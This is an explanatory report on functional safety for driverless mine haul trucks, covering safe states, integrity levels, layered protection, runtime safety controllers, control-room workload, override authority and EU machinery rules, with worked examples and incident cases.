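On some ground, stopping is the most dangerous thing a truck can do. On the wet 10% descent in the earlier example, the truck had almost no net braking, so trying to stop would probably make it slide. It might be safer to hold a low speed with its electric braking until it reached level ground. At 10 km/h, the last 300 m of the ramp would take 108 seconds, and the truck would have no link to the control room throughout, so the control system would need to have reserved the whole stretch in advance. A simpler rule would be to keep trucks off ramps where they cannot stop.

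Fire creates a different problem because, as Malm and colleagues warn, smoke in a mine can suffocate people far from the accident. If a burning loader stops in a tunnel that carries fresh air to a crew, its smoke may reach them, but driving it somewhere else could spread the fire. ISO requires a fire suppression system where the risk assessment calls for one, and the system may work automatically or remotely. The Queensland inspectorate describes a dump truck whose tyre touched hot material at a tip and caught fire. If a driverless truck lost its link at that moment, it could stop with its tyre still on the hot material.

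Stopping beneath an unstable rock face is a poor safe state for a loader, because falling rock may crush the machine and whoever goes to fetch it. Backing out along the route it has just driven could be safer, provided its position and rear sensors still work. The department's code lists approaching a failed machine as a risk in its own right.

Some equipment protects people only while it is running. The inspectorate counted 42 reports in August 2023 of people having to withdraw from part of an underground coal mine although gas was within its limit. Loss of power caused 38 of them, and half of those involved auxiliary fans. A fan that trips on a fault may save its motor, but the people who depend on its air have to leave. Such ventilation needs a fail-operational design, such as a standby fan with its own power supply. The inspectorate also objected to mines repeatedly resetting tripped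 fans and power supplies without finding the cause, and asked whether their limit was two trips, four, nine or twelve.

### Where remote driving is allowed

Someone can drive a stranded machine remotely, but the link may fail again. Brettin and colleagues consider an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls for a remote driver. If the connection fails halfway through, the remote driver can no longer steer, and the car is in a place its own software was not designed for.

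They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can carry out a suitable emergency manoeuvre without a connection. They don't consider every stop suitable. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, braking this way could be unsafe.

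The rule resembles the definition of an operating envelope. Let *x* be the vehicle's present situation and *M*(*x*) the set of manoeuvres it can carry out from there by itself. One way to write the permitted region is

*T* = {*x* : some *m* in *M*(*x*) has a risk no greater than *r*},

where *r* is the highest acceptable risk. The quality of the connection does not appear in the formula. Brettin and colleagues consider this the main benefit, because nobody can guarantee a connection that depends on masts and traffic outside the vehicle maker's control.

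This rule reduces the area in which the vehicle can operate. Companies often present remote driving as a way to go where the automation cannot, but the rule allows it only where the vehicle can still perform the emergency manoeuvre. The researchers propose a separate system on the vehicle that does nothing except reach a minimal risk condition. They acknowledge that it may have to work in the same conditions that the main software could not handle. They argue from definitions and a worked example, and have not built and tested such a system in this paper. They also allow for exceptions, such as a rescue in a natural disaster, where driving without a fallback might prevent greater harm.

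The rule applies readily to mines. After the 2021 near miss, WorkSafe WA suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by tele-remote operation, which would keep people off the ladders. But a remote driver would have depended on the same failing network. Even with a weak connection, the mine could still move a truck remotely across level ground, where it can stop by itself if the signal drops. A truck on an icy ramp can't do that, so the mine would have to treat the road before anyone drove the truck down.

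## How reliable a safety function must be

A truck that loses its link will stop only if its timer, computer and brakes all work at that moment. These parts sometimes fail, so a mine operator needs to know how often each safety function is allowed to fail, and whether the one it has bought fails less often than that.

### From a hazard to a target

Functional safety deals with those questions. The IEC, which publishes the main international standard, IEC 61508, defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2022). The definition covers a light curtain that stops the trucks but not a windrow, which has no inputs.

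Engineers start with a hazard, such as a driverless truck that loses its communication link and keeps driving. They define a safety function that controls the hazard, in terms precise enough to test. For example, if no valid message arrives for one second, the system applies the service brakes and holds the truck still. They then set a reliability target based on the risk and must show that the equipment meets it.

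The target risk reduction is how often the harm would occur without the function, divided by how often the site can tolerate it. In an example from IEC, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without the function. A function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers that to one death about every 800 years, but doesn't make the accident itself less deadly.

### Integrity levels and performance levels

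IEC 61508 sorts reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act less than once a year, the level limits its probability of failing when needed. SIL 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For functions in frequent or constant use, such as brakes, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists these hourly limits. ISO 13849, the general standard for machine control systems, uses the same hourly scale for its performance levels, which run from a to e.

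| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | One failure in a fleet of 50 trucks every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a | 10 to 100 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b | 3 to 11 months |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c | 11 months to 2.7 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | 2.7 to 27 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | 27 to 270 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – | 270 to 2,700 years |

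The last column assumes that each truck runs 20 hours a day. A dangerous failure does not always cause an accident, since brakes can fail on a level road with nothing ahead. *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, treats 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest dangerous failure rate anyone can claim.

A SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to brake, so a mine that buys SIL 2 components may not get a SIL 2 function. Suppose the receiver and the computer each fail dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the brake valve at 8 × 10⁻⁷. Each part alone falls in the SIL 2 band. But the function needs all three to work, so their rates add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

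Builders use methods borrowed from ISO 13849 to show that earth-moving equipment meets its target. According to ISO, these cover the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests catch, and the system's architecture. A valve with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years fails dangerously about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If self-tests catch nine in ten of these failures, and the truck stops safely each time, the rate of dangerous failures without a safe stop is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trust & Safety* that the standards require redundant controls with fault detection for higher risks.

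This arithmetic works for parts that wear out. IEC calls their failures random and separates them from systematic ones, such as a software bug or a missing requirement. Adding a second identical computer protects against a failed chip but not against a bug, because both computers will contain it. Nobody can look up the failure rate of a design mistake, so IEC 61508 calls for stricter development, review and testing at each higher level. A SIL is therefore partly a measured rate and partly a judgement about how carefully people worked.

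### What a haul truck needs

For earth-moving machines, builders can take the required levels from a table. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2018), the first part of the ISO 19014 series, sets out the analysis behind the levels, which also run upwards from "a". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Earth-Moving Machinery* (2024) reprints the fifth part, which applies that analysis to common machines. These are some of its results for the largest rigid dump trucks, covering five failures that are all in the top severity class.

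| Failure | Share of time someone is exposed | What could prevent harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service brakes do not apply | 25% | Driver reaches for the parking brake | d |
| Truck steers towards a high wall | 81% | Windrow may hold the truck | d |
| Service brakes apply by themselves and cause a skid | 4% | Windrow may hold the truck | c |
| Parking brake does not hold, driver out of the cab | 0.5% | Nothing | c |
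| Truck speeds up by itself | 50% | Driver presses the brake pedal | b |

The 25% in the first row comes from multiplying three estimates. The truck spends 90% of its time travelling. A brake failure is dangerous for 28% of that time, when the truck is either going downhill on a curve (45% × 40%) or trying to stop (10%). The driver is in the cab 100% of the time.

Unwanted acceleration exposes the driver to danger for twice as long as brake failure does, but its required level is two steps lower, b instead of d, because the analysts assumed that the driver would notice the truck gaining speed and press a pedal within reach. Under ISO 13849, the highest permitted failure rate at level b is ten times that at level d. A driverless truck has no driver to respond this way, so the reason for accepting the higher rate does not apply to it.

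Removing the driver removes the person most exposed to unwanted acceleration, but also the person who could press the brake pedal. The standard puts the chance that a light vehicle or pedestrian is in the danger area of a haul road at 5%, so without a driver, exposure would fall from 50% to about 2.5%. The tables give level d to a steering failure that hits a light vehicle, where exposure is 4.5% and the driver has almost no chance to react. By that comparison, the speed control of a driverless truck would need level d instead of b. This is a rough reading of the tables, and a builder would have to carry out a full analysis.

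Gareth Topham, who led functional safety at Rio Tinto, introduced an industry guideline in 2020. He told International Mining at the time that removing people from a mine removes a potential control, because they deal with degraded modes and unexpected situations every day.

Having the truck's computer apply the brakes in the driver's place may justify a lower level, but only if the brakes don't depend on whatever made the truck speed up. The final vote on ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, a draft revision of the tables, ended on 21 August 2026. The draft keeps the rule that a listed level does not apply if the failing system and its backup share a control unit. On a driverless truck, one computer may well command both throttle and brakes. According to the draft, the retarder may also be the main means of slowing an electric-drive machine, as it was on the 830E. A builder would then have to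 assess the retarder as a safety function.

### Layers of protection

Most sites rely on more than one safety function for the worst hazards. Layers-of-protection analysis, one of the methods the Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests, estimates their combined effect by multiplying how often a dangerous situation arises by each layer's probability of failing to deal with it.

Suppose that 10 times a year a driverless truck and a manned vehicle are on conflicting paths. The traffic system misses 1 conflict in 100, and the truck's onboard detection misses 1 obstacle in 10. If a collision follows whenever both miss, the expected rate is

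10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year,

or one collision in 100 years. The numbers are invented, but the method is the standard one. It contains an assumption, which is that onboard detection still misses only 1 in 10 on the occasions when the traffic system has already failed.

A positioning error could break that assumption. If the truck's position estimate is one lane too far to the left, the traffic system may detect no conflict, and the onboard software may discard the oncoming vehicle because it seems to be outside the truck's lane. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

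Let β be the share of the first layer's failures that also defeat the second. With *f* conflicts a year and miss probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the collision rate is

*f* × *p*₁ × (β + (1 − β) × *p*₂)

If β is one half, the bracketed term is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The rate rises to 0.055 a year, or about one collision every 18 years, even though each layer is as reliable as before when tested alone.

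| Design | One collision in about |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 100 years |
| Two layers, half the first layer's failures shared | 18 years |
| The same, plus a third layer with the same weakness | 20 years |
| Two layers, one tenth of the first layer's failures shared | 53 years |
| Two layers, half shared, plus an independent third layer | 180 years |

The added layers in the third and fifth rows each miss 1 in 10 conflicts when nothing else has gone wrong. The one that shares a weakness with the existing layers adds less than two years to the time between collisions. A hundred more like it would not extend that time past 20 years, because the shared cause alone produces a collision every 20 years. An independent layer, such as a separate road that removes nine conflicts in ten, makes the time between collisions ten times as long. When a builder proposes another layer, the mine's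 operators should ask what could disable it at the same time as the others.

HSE's guidance suggests several ways to keep layers independent: different technologies, separate utilities, separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical distance. On a truck, that might mean a radar that works without the map or satellite position, with its own power supply and a connection to the brakes that bypasses the main computer.

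A mine is unlikely to be able to estimate β from its own records. In the example, the traffic system misses one conflict a decade, so it would take decades to collect a handful of cases that test the second layer. Engineers have to estimate β by tracing what the layers share, or by deliberately feeding both a fault such as a false position. Pooled near-miss reports from many mines would also help.

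### A simple controller over a complex planner

HSE also prefers simple technical measures to complex ones. Route planning for a fleet is complex, and nobody can check every command that a large planning program might issue. Runtime assurance removes the need to check them all. The planner drives the truck, while a small safety controller monitors a few quantities and takes over if the planner is about to break a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, and the safety controller in the shared-tunnel design plays a similar role.

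The hard part is deciding when the safety controller should take over from the planner. It must do so before the truck reaches the limit. The planner may keep control only if the safety controller will still be able to take over at the next check and bring the truck to a safe state, whatever the planner does in the meantime.

At 40 km/h on a dry, level road, the example truck needs 48 m to stop. If the safety controller checks ten times a second, the truck travels 1.1 m between checks, so the controller has to act once the clear road ahead falls to about 49 m. If it waited until only 40 m were clear, the truck would still be moving at about 20 km/h when it hit the obstacle. On the wet road, the threshold is 79 m.

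The simple part therefore has to be small enough for engineers to verify completely, with a known worst-case response time. It has to measure what it checks without relying on the planner, and its command to the brakes must take effect even if the planner has crashed or is sending the opposite command. A safe action must also be available everywhere the planner may take the truck, so the truck has to be kept off any ramp where braking would start a slide.

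The builder also has to consider the planner's quality. HSE notes that failures in an ordinary control system can increase the demands on the safety system behind it. If the planner issues a dangerous command once a year and the safety controller fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If a software update makes the planner issue a dangerous command every week, an accident happens about every 19 years with the same controller.

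Speed, position and the age of the last message suit this design because a short program can compare each with a limit. Obstacles are harder to handle, because a simple controller that brakes for anything reflecting a laser beam in the truck's path would also brake for dust. Telling dust from a person takes more elaborate perception, often a neural network, and the safety controller is then no longer simple. Designers of checks on AI agents face a similar difficulty when a check has to interpret what an action means.

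### When everything works as specified

Neither the layers nor the safety controller will help if the engineers specified the wrong thing. An HSE study, which IEC summarises, traced each of 34 control-system incidents, mostly on chemical plants and machinery, to the stage of work where it originated.

| Stage | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
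| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore in place before the equipment entered service. The sample is small (the 44% represents 15 incidents) and older than commercial driverless haulage, so the exact shares may not hold for mines. But several of the mining incidents fit the pattern. At Wilpinjong, both geofences worked, but neither covered the danger. In the 2021 near miss, the trucks drove off because the condition for restarting had been met. Calculating hardware failure rates would not have revealed either problem.

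ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise without a fault. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning whether the function is good enough when it performs exactly as designed. For example, a laser scanner that meets its data sheet can still fail to detect a water cart through thick dust. In the standard's terms, the dust is a triggering condition and the scanner's weakness in dust is a functional insufficiency.

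Developers using ISO 21448 divide scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They fix or restrict the known hazardous ones, for instance by slowing trucks in dust. They look for unknown hazardous ones using analysis, simulation and driving, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That last step is the weakest, because a fleet that has met no new hazard for a year may have worked in the same weather on the same roads. A mine moves its roads constantly, so it would have to repeat much of the search.

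### Learned perception

Neural networks make the problem worse because their developers never write down a rule for what a person or a truck looks like. Two of the standard methods, counting failures and testing, have problems.

Suppose a network examines 10 images a second and misses a vehicle in 1 image out of 1,000. That is 36 misses an hour, far more than any level in the table of integrity levels allows. The truck may need to miss the vehicle five times in a row before it matters, but these misses are not independent, because successive images are almost identical. A network that misses a grey vehicle against grey rock will probably miss it in all five images, just as two computers running the same program fail on the same bug. If misses were independent, five in a row would happen about once in three million years, which is well within the limit for SIL 4. The network's actual error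 rate depends on how often the truck encounters grey vehicles, and so on the site, the season and the light.

Testing takes too long to show that a safety function is reliable enough. The highest failure rate SIL 2 allows is one in a million hours, and to be 95% confident that a function fails less often than that, a fleet needs about three million hours without a failure. Fifty trucks would take just over eight years, and their software would have to stay the same throughout. Devitt and colleagues argue that frequent updates already make traditional certification before deployment impractical, and suggest automating part of the assurance so that it continues while the machine is in use.

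In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology that can meet existing functional safety standards, technology that cannot fully meet them but may be acceptable with extra measures, and technology for which no adequate measures are known. A deep network that detects people would not normally belong in the first class. The extra measures can include a non-AI monitor, whose usefulness again depends on what it can detect. As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add them.

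ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, goes further for road vehicles. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, specify and check the data used to train and test it, argue from evidence that the component's remaining errors are tolerable, and monitor the component after release. It has no table for converting a network's accuracy into a SIL, and such a table would be hard to defend.

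Neither document is specific to mining, and the Global Mining Guidelines Group has complained, according to Mining Magazine, of a "lack of clarity" about which functional safety standards apply to autonomous systems. According to ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2022), the second part of ISO 19014 excludes cameras and radar that do not affect the machine's motion. This exclusion does not cover the radar on a driverless truck, because that radar can apply the brakes. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the second part this October.

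Researchers have also tried to estimate how far a vehicle's perception can be trusted while it is driving. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) tie such an estimate to the operational design domain (ODD) of a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that could contribute to it, including fog, darkness and speed. They turn the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability table for each. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly developers have tested the detector, and how uncertain the detector is. To measure that uncertainty, the software runs the detector several times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs. As the weather changes,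 the car feeds current conditions into the network and gets an updated confidence score.

The results are limited. The researchers ran the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with scripted weather changes, and showed that it produced a confidence value. They report no comparison with ordinary uncertainty estimates and no reduction in collisions. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so the confidence value partly reflects their opinions. Where a hazard needs several causes at once, the method multiplies their probabilities, which assumes the causes are independent, the same assumption that turned 18 years into 100.

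They also used simulation records to learn the boundaries of the ODD, and the published rules contradict each other. In the same light and fog, one rule puts any speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if rain is light. A third allows those higher speeds in heavier rain only when visibility is worse, assuming fog has the same unit in the rule as in the paper's table of conditions. An engineer reviewing the rules by hand would probably catch these problems, which a car applying them automatically would miss.

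A mine could still use a score of this kind to slow or stop the truck when confidence falls. The mine would lose some production if the score were wrong. But letting the truck exceed its written limits when confidence is high would make its safety depend on a number that nobody has yet tested against real collisions.

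## Who may override or change the envelope

People currently make most changes to the operating envelope, for instance when a crew moves a road or a manager approves a new type of work. Software would be changing it too if a confidence score could raise a truck's speed limit. People also make decisions inside the envelope, such as which truck takes a load and when a stopped one may restart. A mine has to decide who may do each of these things and what they must check first.

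### Who may do what

A controller's login may let them edit the map even if the site's rules reserve that job for surveyors. So a mine needs both a rule about who may make a change and software that enforces it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends authority levels, approval before anyone changes a setting, and access controls on who can put a change into the live system and when. Its code of practice doesn't assign these rights to particular jobs, but the table shows one way to assign them.

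| Action | Who could hold the right | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a machine | Every controller, and anyone on site with a stop device | None |
| Assign a load | Controller | Software confirms that the job is within the envelope |
| Restart a stopped machine | Controller, after a field worker reports the area clear | Why it stopped, and where everyone nearby is |
| Override a safety function | One named person on each shift | What else will protect people while the function is off |
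| Release a new road on the map | Controller, after the road crew confirms it is ready | Survey, signs and notice to drivers |
| Raise a limit or add a task | Mine operator, with the system builder's written agreement | Risk assessment and test results |
| Install new software | Mine operator, using a version the builder has tested | Tests on site |

Stopping needs the least authority because an unnecessary stop on level ground delays work by only a few minutes, whereas an unnecessary restart can kill someone. Restarting takes two people because only the controller can see the rest of the fleet and only the field worker can see the truck's ladder. The department's list of risks includes a remote restart by someone who does not know what is happening around the machine.

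Overrides are sometimes necessary. A truck that has stopped with a boulder against its bumper may not move until someone overrides the stop. But in the 2021 near miss, people could override functions that the mine relied on as critical safety controls. A safer override would apply to one machine and one function, appear on every controller's screen and expire automatically. The system that Wilpinjong installed after its collision comes close, since a controller can suspend a dozer's stop for only 30 seconds. Even so, a dozer moving at 5 km/h covers 42 m in that time, twice the 20 m stopping radius, so it could still hit something if the controller sends it in the wrong direction.

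Raising a limit should require the consent of both the builder, which knows how the brakes and software behave, and the mine operator, which knows the roads. If the builder can update a truck remotely without the mine's consent, the truck may start work with software the site hasn't tested.

The regulator's inspectors can order work to stop, but they don't choose the speed limit on a ramp. In its 2015 code, the department treated the introduction of driverless machines at an existing mine as a substantial change and expected the company to file an addendum to its project management plan. The mine's own procedures govern most later changes.

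### One controller, many trucks

All of this assumes the controller has time to check. Suppose one controller supervises 20 trucks, and each needs attention once an hour for an average of two minutes. That is 40 minutes of work an hour. Even with 20 minutes to spare, a truck will often have to wait, because the requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others.

In a simple queueing model, the average wait is *ρs*/(1 − *ρ*), where *s* is the average time per request and *ρ* is the share of the hour the controller is busy. With 20 trucks, *ρ* is two thirds and the average wait is 4 minutes; with 25 trucks, the wait is 10 minutes. If it rains and each of the 20 trucks needs attention twice an hour, the controller has 80 minutes of work every hour, and the queue keeps growing until the rain stops or someone helps.

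These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for any fleet, because bad weather and network failures affect many trucks at once. A mine that staffs its control room for an average hour will have too few people when many trucks need help. Even a 4-minute wait is too long for some hazards, since a truck at 40 km/h travels 2.7 km in that time. Hazards that need a response within seconds have to trigger one automatically.

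A controller's attention is the other limit. At Wilpinjong, the trainee controller was looking into a fault on one dozer when another dozer hit the excavator. More cameras would not necessarily have helped, because a person can look at only one thing at a time.

When alarms are frequent and rarely signal danger, people very likely learn to dismiss them without reading them. Suppose a controller gets an alarm every six minutes, or 120 in a 12-hour shift, and only one alarm in a week of seven shifts signals real danger. A controller who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 839 times out of 840. Removing alarms that need no action will change those odds, but telling controllers to be more vigilant won't.

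Controllers can also mistake one mode for another, as the operators on the ground did in the 2021 near miss. On a busy screen, a small icon may be the only difference between two stationary trucks in different modes. A shift change can lead to further mistakes if the outgoing controller forgets to mention an override or a closed road.

### What researchers have found in control rooms

Most of the research on these problems is small and qualitative. At one underground mine with automated loaders, researchers interviewed ten people, five of them control-room operators, and spent three days observing. The operators could no longer hear or feel the loader, and they worked out what was happening from system alerts and conversations with colleagues. The quality of handovers varied, and the Wi-Fi sometimes dropped out. Some operators found the work more demanding than others did, so automation had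 not made everyone's job easier. The study covered too few people, all at one mine, to show how common these problems are.

Fieldwork on the controller's job has found weaknesses in how the job is designed and how controllers are trained, and a shortage of suitable candidates. The research included observation and interviews with ten controllers in a live control room that ran 100 driverless trucks. The shortage matters because the Western Australian code lists the loss of competent staff as a risk, and experienced controllers take a lot of unwritten knowledge with them when they leave.

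*Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, a review by Burgess-Limerick and Haight for NIOSH, the US occupational safety research institute, draws on published literature, an analysis of incidents, and visits to mines in Australia, Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. A University of Queensland white paper, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), concludes that more automation will probably improve safety overall but also introduce new kinds of failure, including loss of situation awareness, communication difficulties and excessive workload. It criticises existing guidelines for giving too little attention to how people and technology work together.

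That criticism seems fair. Under the Western Australian code, mines should consider human factors, but there is no maximum number of trucks per controller and no limit on alarms, so a mine could comply and still have a controller who cannot keep up.

### What the EU will require of a supervisor

European law will soon be more specific about what someone supervising a driverless machine may do. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It excludes mine winding gear, but not mining machines in general. It uses "supervisor" for the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, who is roughly equivalent to the controller at a mine.

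Under the regulation, the supervisor receives information and alerts remotely and can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must accept these orders only when its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, either directly or indirectly, such as through a camera. It must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

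The supervisor need not watch all the time, because the regulation defines supervision as "non permanent surveillance". But the information they receive must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and must include an alert when something dangerous is happening or about to happen. The supervision clause sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a controller could receive a complete view from each of twenty trucks but have time to look at only three.

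Read literally, the condition about visibility applies to stopping as well as starting. A supervisor whose camera had failed would then be unable to stop the machine remotely, just when they might most want to. It's hard to believe the drafters intended this, and a manufacturer would want to clarify the point before designing a stop button around it.

The regulation is stricter about overrides. The machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives an order, so a start command should not make a truck move when a person is in front of it. A 30-second override like Wilpinjong's would be hard to provide through the supervisory function, and a builder might have to put it in a separate manual mode with its own protections. Assigning loads also does not fit easily into the short list of orders the regulation permits, which suggests it belongs in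 a separate system.

Depending on the risk assessment, the manufacturer must also ensure that the machine works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, detects people and obstacles nearby, or both. The instructions must describe the machine's intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A mine in Sweden that moved such a machine to a different kind of site could therefore compare the new site with the instructions.

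A later change, including a digital one, can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

This definition can leave out a change as significant as raising a truck's speed limit from 40 to 50 km/h. On a dry, level road, the example truck's stopping distance would grow from 48 m to 69 m. If its sensors reliably detect obstacles only up to 60 m away, the mine would need better sensors and probably changes to the safety control system, so the change could be a substantial modification. If the sensors already reach 100 m, it might not be one, although the truck would be moving faster when it hit anything it failed to detect. A mine should assess the change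 in both cases, whether or not it legally counts as a substantial modification.

The regulation does not apply until 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The original text gave the date as 14 January, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, lists the corrected dates. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there will be no transition period.

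The EU has already changed its rules for AI in machinery through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

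Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves a gap, because standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't contain. If the Commission uses all its time, the gap will last about eighteen months after the machinery rules take effect. The article also claims that the machinery rules contain no equivalent obligations specific to AI. That is true of subjects such as data governance, but Gowling WLG points to requirements that machines that learn stay within defined limits however their behaviour evolves. An outside body must also assess machine learning that performs a safety function.

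### From the first assessment to the next change

An envelope has to change as the mine does, and whoever has the authority to change it needs a procedure to follow. The Western Australian code starts with a full risk assessment before the company decides whether to automate. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Seligmann, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, compares four methods of finding hazards in three case studies, one of them on people working around driverless surface haulage. It looks at which methods were effective and also at which ones users would accept, which matters because staff may avoid even a thorough method.

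Commissioning then tests the machine against the assessment. The code recommends separate tests of safety systems, operating performance and how the system works with everything else on site, using the builder's procedures. Staff record each result and any defect, and the two companies agree on how to handle defects that remain at hand-over. If the sensors missed test objects in heavy dust, for example, the mine might start work with a rule that trucks stop in dust, and remove it only after a successful retest.

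After commissioning, the mine allows more operating conditions in stages. EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes an example at the Havana Pit, a gold mine. The company converted six Komatsu trucks already in use and tested its system at another site, Mulgarrie. In July 2026, it announced that the six trucks were working in production without safety drivers, on day shifts only. It said the day shifts were also preparing the site team for night work.

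Starting with daytime runs makes sense even if a truck's lasers work in the dark, because the people around it can see better and more staff are likely to be available if something goes wrong. But the company's own announcement includes no incident figures or criteria for deciding when the fleet is ready to run at night.

A good month of day shifts would not settle the matter. By the same statistics that call for three million clean hours at SIL 2, a fleet with 30 clean days could still have a serious failure every ten days on average. A month of daylight also provides no evidence about darkness, tired drivers or headlights shining into cameras, so the trucks' ability to stop at night has to be tested at night. A staged start is still useful because it exposes obvious faults early and gives people practice.

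The change to 50 km/h would go through the same steps on a smaller scale. The builder confirms that the brakes and response time are good enough at the new speed. Engineers recalculate the stopping distance, which on a wet, level road would be 117 m, so the separate limit for wet roads has to stay. They check that the traffic system reserves enough road ahead of each truck. The mine then tests one truck on a closed stretch, tells drivers of manned vehicles to expect faster trucks, and introduces the new limit on one road before using it elsewhere.

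The code calls for mines to log changes to the control system, its parameters and working practices. A useful entry would give both the old and new values, so that staff can reverse the change without phoning the person who made it. The code also calls for testing after repairs, component upgrades and system changes, and for a process for retraining and reassessing the people affected.

Periodic audits look for changes that bypassed this process. The auditor compares the live settings with the log, and any change that isn't logged is unauthorised. If audits are six months apart, an unauthorised change will go unnoticed for three months on average. A program that made the same comparison every night would cut that to half a day, although someone would still have to inspect the roads and check that people follow the procedures.

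### A turning loop that existed only in software

The water-cart collision shows what can happen when a mine changes the map without changing the ground to match. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, Significant Incident Report No. 226, describes the full sequence of events but does not name the mine or date the accident.

Driverless trucks were hauling waste rock in an open pit on a night shift. The controller directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor. The truck could follow the loop because someone had released it for use in the control system. But no signs or markings on the ground showed the intersection, and nobody had told drivers what it was for.

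A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a display that could show the truck's path, but was not fully aware that the truck was about to turn across the road. The driver tried to get out of the way after realising this. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time to prevent the collision. The truck was significantly damaged and the driver had minor injuries.

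WorkSafe WA listed inadequate change management as a contributory cause. On this account, the truck was following an assigned path on a released road, and the driver could not tell from the road that there was a junction. The display was the only link between the system's map and the road the driver saw, and it depended on the driver looking at a screen while driving a heavy vehicle at night.

The report doesn't give the distance between the vehicles when the truck detected the cart, so we can't work out what speed would have been safe. But a low speed limit at new junctions would have let the truck stop in a much shorter distance. The example truck needs 16 m to stop from 20 km/h on a dry, level road, a third of the distance it needs from 40 km/h.

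A better fix is for the software to keep the loop closed after the planner draws it, until a member of the road crew confirms from the site that the signs are up and the controller has told drivers about the loop. A checklist would also help, but the software lock is better because a busy controller could forget a checklist.

### Small changes and slow approvals

The water-cart mine's procedure failed for one road. Other mines may widen the use of their machines so gradually that nobody sees a reason to start the procedure. The NSW Resources Regulator warns mines about the temptation to use autonomous machines more broadly without proper risk management, which it says can weaken existing controls and hide the need for new ones. Wilpinjong's growth from one semi-autonomous dozer to four is an example.

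Each change can look harmless because people compare it with the previous one. Suppose a mine makes ten changes in a year, and each increases the risk of a collision by 5%. The risk has then risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. Comparing each proposal with the last full assessment would reveal the total increase. The mine could also require a new full assessment after a set number of changes, or whenever the fleet grows by a quarter.

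Fleet size should be its own trigger because encounters grow faster than the number of machines. Doubling a fleet from six trucks to 12 raises the number of pairs that could collide from 15 to 66. The controller's workload also grows, and the queueing example shows that five extra trucks can more than double the wait.

But approvals also delay changes that would save time. Driving 3 km of flat road at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 54 seconds. If each of 20 trucks makes the trip 24 times a shift, the fleet saves about seven truck-hours a shift. The production manager will know that a two-week review covering 28 shifts therefore loses about 200 truck-hours.

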